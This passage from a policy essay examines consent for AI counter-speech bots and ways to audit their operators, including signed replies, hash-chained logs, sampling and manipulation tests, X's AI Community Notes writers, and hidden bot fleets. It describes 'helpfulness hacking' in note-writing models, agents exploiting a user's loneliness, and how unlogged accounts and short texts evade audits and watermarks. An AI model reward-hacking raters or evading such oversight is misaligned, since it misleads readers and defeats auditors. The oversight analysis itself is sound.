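Another team had already worked on r/ChangeMyView with permission. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes a browser extension that warned people when a discussion was likely to turn nasty and showed whether their draft reply would make it worse. The researchers reasoned that bad advice could hurt everyone in a discussion, including people who hadn't installed the extension, so the community should have a say. They got the moderators' agreement and helped write an announcement, which the moderators pinned so that anyone could ask questions or object. Users then chose whether to sign up.

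Only 47 people finished the first phase of the study and 14 the second. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were probably more interested in civility than the average user, which suggests that a tool like this reaches people who already want to behave better.

Foote and colleagues wanted to reach people who had behaved badly, and they asked both moderators and users for consent. They approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities, and seven communities eventually took part. The team then invited users through the moderators' message system, and its chatbots contacted only those who accepted. Between 9% and 20% accepted, depending on the invitation.

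Asking both communities and users for consent greatly reduces an agent's reach. Seven communities agreed after 58 approaches, a rate of about 12%, and about 12% of invited users accepted. If the other communities had similar numbers of toxic users, only about 1.5% of toxic users across all the communities would have agreed to talk. Those who most needed the conversation may well be among the other 98.5%. The response rates alone can't show this, but the participants with the worst histories were hostile, which suggests that people like them were seldom keen to accept.

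How the team asked also affects how much the agreement means. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, so people who accepted it knew what the chatbot would bring up. The second invitation did not mention the comment, although the team had also given it to the chatbots those people would talk to. An invitation from moderators who have just removed someone's comment may feel like an order, even if declining has no consequences.

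### Bots that users summon

On X, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and get a public answer. "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a later count of about 1.56 million.

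The answers are useful but far from perfect. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later comparison on 188 posts, the Grok-3 model agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

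A person who summons a bot clearly consents to its reply, but the person it corrects is often someone else. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that nearly 80% of requests were replies in existing threads. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so Republicans probably receive more unrequested corrections from bots.

Still, when a user asks a bot about a post, the post's author has less reason to complain than someone whom an agent tracked down. A person read the post, doubted it and decided to bring in the bot, much as they might have pasted a link. The number of replies also depends on how many people ask. Users could summon Grok repeatedly to humiliate one person, but it would take many of them.

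Bots that reply only when summoned won't do most of what counter-speech operators want. People who post hate don't usually ask a bot to contradict them, and when everyone in a thread shares the hostility, as with the coded posts that Huang traced on Bluesky, nobody else asks either. Few onlookers see the replies, since the median Grok reply in *Asking Grok* had only 44 views.

X's Community Notes offer another way to get agreement. These corrections appear under a post once enough contributors rate them helpful. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that eight AI bots contribute about 10% of the notes. The bots don't need permission from the post's author, but other users decide whether everyone sees the bots' notes. Even so, one proposed note that X never approved spread through screenshots. It wrongly said that a video of a 2025 protest in Boston dated from 2017, and Senator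 Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet he later deleted.

### Answering hate without permission

A reply to a hateful speaker doesn't require the speaker's consent, even if the reply is automated, as long as the platform allows bots. A man who calls refugee families parasites hasn't asked for their consent, and it would be absurd if they needed his to answer. They could also ask a friend or a spokesman to answer for them, and it is hard to see why they couldn't use software.

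An outside operator has a weaker claim than the families, because usually nobody has attacked it or asked for its help. It can still object to the post, as any member of the public can. But if it says it speaks for the families, it needs their consent, and they may not want the thread to get more attention.

Mining the man's data is different from answering his post, which requires reading the post and perhaps the thread around it, but not finding out where he lives or whether his marriage has ended. His comments about refugees justify a response to those comments. Some people would say that he has also forfeited his privacy, but a detector would be used to identify people like him, and most of those it flagged could be innocent, as in the earlier worked example.

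This makes it harder to find out whether replies work. The field experiments tracked people's later posts for weeks, most of them without permission. An operator that does the same to measure its success is also studying people, even if it calls the activity something else. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only counts, such as hateful posts per week, and discard the text. The reply could link to a page that explains the tracking and lets people opt out. That would satisfy much of what Hurst asks for, although some people would behave differently once they knew they were being tracked. Sen and colleagues note that informing people afterwards has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies, which is a reason to put the link in the reply.

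The previous section considered letting software read someone's earlier posts to avoid rebuking a joke or a person in crisis. This may be justified for the person's own protection, but here too the operator can't say that the person agreed unless it discloses the practice.

### Who can speak for a community

Hurst argues that researchers who work in a community need the consent of whoever has authority there. The rule was originally meant for rural communities, but it also applies to schools, where nobody would run an experiment without asking the administration. She thinks Reddit's moderators have a similar role, because they have taken on a duty to protect the space and enforce its rules.

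A moderators' ban on undisclosed AI gives members protection they can't provide alone, even though most moderators are unelected and some are petty or absent. On r/ChangeMyView, the ban gave readers some reason to treat "I am a survivor" as testimony. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the subreddit had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". One undetected operator can take that away from everybody, including people its bots never replied to. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that research rules may therefore need to cover harm to communities as well as individual consent.

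Moderators decide who may take part in a community, so they can refuse an agent on behalf of everyone. Their power to consent for members is more limited. They can let an agent in to post labelled replies, but they can't agree on a member's behalf to have software infer that member's ethnicity or politics, just as a head teacher can't consent to a search of the pupils' diaries.

Asking moderators for consent also fails when the moderators share the hate. The people who run a forum devoted to attacking refugees would refuse any counter-speech agent, and the refugees have no say there. An operator that respected the refusal would leave members' posts inside the forum unanswered. It could still reply to those members when they posted in the town's group, if that group allowed it, and report threats to the platform. Entering the forum in disguise would require a justification like the one for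 Hutchins's decoy, with evidence that doing so protected someone.

X and Bluesky have no moderators for individual threads, so an operator there can ask only the company for permission. That permission is no better evidence of what users want than the company's terms of service are. If platforms offered a setting that blocked replies from automated accounts, users could decide for themselves. Some people who post hate would switch it on, and operators would have to accept that, because users would have no real choice if operators could override the setting. Onlookers could still read a labelled correction posted elsewhere, and the families on Mill Lane could still answer in person.

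## How compliance could be checked

The man on Mill Lane can see whether a reply carries a label. He can't see whether the software searched two years of his comments before writing it, and neither can the moderators who let it into the group. How much an outsider can check depends on which promise the operator made:

| Norm | Example of a breach | Who could notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
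| Disclosure | The label names a residents' association, but a developer pays for the account | Anyone, if the label is missing; usually only the platform or an auditor, if it is false | Payment and account records |
| Honesty | "No refugee family got a council flat last year" | Anyone who looks up the figure | The reply, and the sources as they stood when the agent posted it |
| Non-manipulation | The agent invites the man to a meeting because he seems lonely | Perhaps nobody outside the operator | The model's instructions, its training and the information it received about him |
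| Consent | The agent keeps replying after he opts out, or reads his history without permission | The man or the moderators, for unwanted replies; the platform, for unwanted reading | Opt-out requests, permissions and records of what the software fetched |

Honesty is the easiest of these to check from outside, because anyone can compare a public statement about the flats with the council's website without knowing who wrote it or why. Whether the invitation to a meeting is manipulative depends on why the software chose it, and only the operator's own records can show that.

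### Labels and signatures

An account label costs almost nothing, but anyone can copy the name and picture of the council's bot and post false figures under them. A digital signature prevents this kind of impersonation:

1. The council creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its website.
2. When the agent writes a reply, it uses the private key to compute a signature from the text, the time and the address of the post it is answering.
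3. The reader's app checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a word, or copied the reply beneath a different post, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the council's key signed the reply. It doesn't guarantee that the figures are right, and a missing signature doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Signatures are mainly useful for holding operators responsible, because the council can't later deny sending a signed message unless it claims that someone stole the key.

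Signatures could support the disclosure that European regulators now expect. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets Article 50 of the AI Act as requiring AI agents to disclose both that they are machines and on whose behalf they act. The guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems covered. They exclude simple rule-based responders, which might include some bots that send prepared messages, and systems that serve only scientific research. They also exclude AI-written replies that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves, but not replies that people merely could have reviewed.

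### A register of operators

A signature shows which key signed a post, but readers also need to know who owns the key and what the owner wants. A public register could list each operator's legal name, funders and aim, every account it runs, the public key for each account, the communities that have admitted it, and a way to complain or opt out. A reader who saw fifty objections to the word "parasites" could then find out that one operator had posted them all. Agents could also check the register to avoid joining a thread where another agent had already replied.

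Somebody would have to verify the entries. Even an accurate entry could tell readers very little, for example if the developer set up a company called Friends of Mill Lane and registered that. Requiring operators to name whoever ultimately pays would help, although many countries' company registers require this and people still evade it. The registrar should record aims without approving them, because otherwise it would decide which causes deserve automated advocacy.

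### Instructions and logs

The campaign for the new flats may not want to publish its agent's full instructions, since opponents could use them to bait the agent. It could instead publish a hash of them, which is a short string, typically of 64 characters, computed from the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a good modern hash function. If the campaign publishes the hash in March and gives an auditor the instructions in June, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The campaign should add some random characters to the text before hashing it, so that opponents can't guess the instructions and confirm the guess by hashing it.

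A matching hash doesn't prove that the agent followed those instructions, or even received them, so the auditor can run the model on some of the same posts and check whether its replies are similar. An operator could also keep the instructions and change the agent's behaviour by retraining the model or feeding it more information about each user. The hash should therefore cover the model version and the code that assembles each prompt.

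The next tool is a log with an entry for every post the agent considers answering. The entry holds the post's address, the detector's score, everything the model received, its draft, any human edits and the final reply. It also contains the hash of the previous entry. If the operator later rewrites entry 400, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 401. Correcting entry 401 would create a mismatch in entry 402, and so on to the end. The operator should have to publish the latest hash every day in a place it can't alter, such as the register, so that it can't rewrite the whole chain without being detected.

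A check that exposes changes to the log won't reveal messages that the operator never logged. To find those, an auditor can compare the log with the platform's own record of what each account posted. A reply that is on the platform but missing from the log is a breach, while one that appears only in the log may have an innocent explanation, such as removal by a moderator.

A complete log would also be a file on thousands of people, many of whom the detector flagged by mistake. The operator can reduce this problem by encrypting the text in a separate store and putting only its hash in the log's hash chain. The operator could then delete someone's data on request without breaking the chain, and auditors could still see that an entry had existed.

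The log should record how long a person spent reviewing each reply, even though the official rules may not require it. Operators who rely on the AI Act's exception for human-reviewed text and follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how they organise the reviews. They need not record each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Those documents alone wouldn't show an inspector whether a review took eight minutes or ten seconds.

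### Checking a sample of claims

With a reliable log, an auditor can draw messages at random, list the factual claims in each and compare them with the sources. The operator should save a copy of each source when it posts, since the council may update its website. The auditor should wait until the operator has published the hashes, then choose the sample using random numbers that the operator couldn't have predicted.

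Suppose an agent posts a million messages, and the auditor checks 300 at random and finds no breach. If a share *p* of the messages were breaches, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1%. But 1% of a million is 10,000, so the agent could still have posted thousands of false or abusive messages.

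To lower the limit to 100 breaches in a million, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 messages and again find no breaches. (The sample needed is roughly 3 divided by the breach rate.) Experts in the study by Martone and colleagues spent an average of eight minutes on a draft. At that pace, checking 300 messages would take 40 hours, and checking 30,000 would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A single breach among the 30,000 would raise the limit to about 158 in a million.

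The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every breach. If they miss half, 300 apparently clean messages rule out only a breach rate above about 2%.

Breaches may also occur close together. If a faulty update made every message false for one day, the agent would post about 2,700 false messages, yet a random sample of 300 from the whole year would have a 44% chance of missing them all. Sampling at least one message from every day would remove that risk.

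An AI model could read all million messages and flag suspicious ones for people to check. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. In the 2025 political persuasion experiments, an AI model's accuracy ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers, but AI judges of counter-speech quality have often disagreed with experts. When Alali and colleagues had AI judges score two replies separately instead of choosing between them, agreement on whether the replies made coherent arguments improved, but the best kappa was only 0.35. An auditor could sensibly use AI to find breaches, but estimate the breach rate by having people check a random sample of all messages, including those the AI didn't flag.

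### Holding back some replies

An agent's replies could be accurate and properly labelled and still make threads worse. To check for this, the operator can have the software skip a random tenth of the posts it would otherwise answer, as a control group. The operator first chooses a secret number and publishes its hash. The software then hashes that number together with each post's address to decide which posts to skip. An auditor who later receives the number can confirm that the operator didn't just skip the posts it expected to go badly.

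An agent would need about 3,500 posts, with 350 left unanswered for comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%, as in the trial by Gennaro and colleagues. A busy agent would soon reach that number. Detecting rarer harms, such as a reply that provokes threats against a refugee family, would take far more posts.

The operator should publish its list of outcomes before it starts, or it could measure twenty things and report the one that improved. The list should include hostile answers and complaints as well as deletions. Even then, comparison with a control group shows only what the replies achieve, not how, so a message that used a man's mother to shame him into deleting his post would count as a success.

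### Looking for manipulation

An auditor with access to the agent can look for manipulation by changing details in a user's history and comparing many replies, since a single reply wouldn't reveal a pattern. Suppose the auditor runs the agent 100 times on the Mill Lane post, with a comment history in which the man posts at noon and mentions his wife. The auditor then edits the history so that he posts after midnight and no longer mentions her, and runs the agent another 100 times. If the invitation to Thursday's meeting appears in 5 of the first hundred replies and 40 of the second, the agent is responding to signs of loneliness.

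This test finds only what the auditor thinks of changing. A broader check is the asymmetry test, which measures whether an agent's methods work better for true claims than for false ones. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit volunteers who agree to talk to an AI that may argue for something false, on the understanding that they will learn the truth at the end.
2. The researchers choose questions that have settled but little-known answers.
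3. They randomly assign each volunteer to hear the agent argue for either the true answer or a false one, under the same instructions.
4. They measure belief before and after, and compare the average change in the two groups.
5. They tell everyone the correct answer and check that nobody leaves believing the false one.

If the agent moved people 10 points towards the true answer and 4 towards the false one, its methods would favour the truth. If the figures were 10 and 9, its methods would work almost as well for false answers as for true ones. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gap of three points with 80% probability would take about 700 people in each group.

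Researchers who test an agent by having it argue for a false answer should leave its honesty rules on. The test would then show how far the agent can mislead people through tone and its selection of true statements, rather than by inventing evidence. Some models may refuse to argue for the false answer at all, in which case the test would produce no result.

Neither test would justify certifying that an agent "does not manipulate". Volunteers in a study may not react as strangers do on social media, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. An operator could also submit a gentler agent for testing, although the published hash makes that harder. An auditor could honestly certify something narrower, such as that the agent's replies didn't change when the auditor added signs of loneliness or grief.

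### AI note writers on X

X already runs a large system for checking what AI writes before most people see it. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI writers to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how the system works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

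A new AI writer must first pass three tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier, and another model must predict that raters would find enough of them helpful. Only five of the 52 accounts that submitted enough notes failed these tests. A writer that passes gets a daily quota based on its record. If its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its total notes, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500.

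Raters see that a note is AI-generated, and they alone decide whether it appears publicly. X doesn't simply count votes. As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain, its algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low, so a note needs approval from people who usually disagree to score well.

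AI writers have done well under these rules. According to Indicator, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's own AI, the Community Writer, is now the largest AI writer. In June it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while receiving 22% of the ratings.

Comparisons between AI and human writers depend on what the researchers hold constant. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of AI notes earned a helpful rating over seven months, about twice the human rate. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer with human notes on the same posts, and found rates of 13.1% for the AI and 18.0% for people. The human notes had usually appeared first and collected more ratings, which raises a note's score. Among raters who had judged every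 note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Audits that rely on approval rates would need to control for similar differences.

Raters can also approve notes that are inaccurate. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to please raters learns to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The Community Writer learns from past ratings, so this risk applies to it, and only a separate check of its claims could measure it. However, raters also notice problems that a fact-checker might let through. R Street reports that their most common complaint about AI notes was that the notes were unnecessary, often because the post made no factual claim.

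The system discloses much less about operators than about notes. Indicator calls the AI contributors anonymous, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one operator may run several accounts. The published code for the Community Writer does list its accounts, and other operators could list theirs too. X releases its data on notes, so outsiders can monitor the system. One public chart, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, uses this data to track the share of helpful notes that AI writes.

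A counter-speech agent that waited for raters would reply after many onlookers had left the thread. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest feed for AI writers and ten hours old when it reached the smallest, and writing and rating could begin only after that. Ratings are also scarce, and a note effectively needs ten of them to appear, so a million replies would require ten million ratings. The quota would be easier to adapt, since a platform could allow an agent more replies as its audit results improved.

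### Agents outside the register

All these tools depend on the operator's cooperation. The developer could register Mill Lane Facts, keep a perfect log for it, and also run fifty unregistered accounts that pose as neighbours. The auditor would find nothing wrong, because the hidden accounts would be missing from both the log and the list of accounts the auditor compares with it.

One way to look for such accounts is to use software that guesses from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* cites research in which people and classifiers could tell AI-written counter-speech from human-written. But finding average differences between two collections of replies is easier than proving where one 40-word reply came from. False accusations would also be common, and some would be made against neighbours who had finally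 decided to speak up. If 1% of a group's replies came from hidden agents, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of human replies would be wrong about 71% of the replies it flagged.

Watermarks allow software to identify a model's text without guessing. The company that provides the model slightly adjusts the model's word choices in a pattern that readers don't notice but matching software can detect. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to watermarking their models' text. The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026).

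The code will do little to expose counter-speech agents, however, because a watermark's pattern needs many words to stand out. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) exempts "very short text", which Freshfields takes to mean anything under 200 tokens. The Llama 2 counter-speech replies described earlier averaged fewer than 100. Companies could instead log what their models write so that someone could check suspicious replies against the log, but the code leaves this optional. Bontcheva and colleagues also judged that methods for detecting unmarked AI content were not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. An operator running an open model on its own computers could leave out the watermark anyway.

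The best evidence of a hidden fleet of accounts is in the platform's own records. If fifty accounts presented as neighbours share a payment card or always log in from the same device, they probably don't belong to fifty different people. Platforms can search for such links freely, but outsiders need permission. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms, gives researchers two routes. They can ask a platform for data that are already public, or apply to national regulators for approval to see data that are not. Payment and login records would require the second route.

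That route is new and slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed on five of seven points. One reason was that it hadn't adequately explained its independence from commercial interests. The European Commission (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

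Even public data have been hard to get from X. The Commission found that X had broken the law by, among other things, banning researchers from collecting public data independently (Tech Policy Press). It later accepted X's plan to fix this, which X has six months to carry out and which includes an outside audit, although the board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate" (Tech Policy Press). A court has also confirmed that researchers can sue for access to public data in the country where they are based. These are improvements, but a town's moderators still couldn't find out in time whether the fifty accounts in a thread belonged to a developer.

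### Proving that someone is a person

A platform could ask people to prove that they are human instead of trying to detect machines. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this without giving the platform anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. When they join a site, their phone uses the credential to produce a pseudonym that works only there. The site can tell that the account belongs to a real person who hasn't already registered, but it can't learn who they are or match them to their accounts elsewhere.

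This would make it much more expensive to run fifty accounts posing as neighbours, because the developer would need fifty people's credentials. It would still be possible, since people could rent out their credentials. The credential also shows only that a person holds the account, so someone could pass the check and then let an agent write the replies all day.

Requiring credentials would burden some honest users. The issuer knows who holds each credential, and if the system were carelessly designed or a government were hostile, that knowledge could be used to trace people. If the site allowed only one account per credential, someone who wanted a second account to post on r/ChangeMyView about an assault might be unable to open one. A refugee family whose papers were lost or still in dispute might not get credentials at all, and would then be shut out of a conversation about themselves.

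A platform could limit these drawbacks by requiring a credential only from accounts that reply to more than, say, fifty strangers a day. Few ordinary users would reach that limit. But the developer's fifty accounts could each send forty replies a day, 2,000 in total, without needing a credential.
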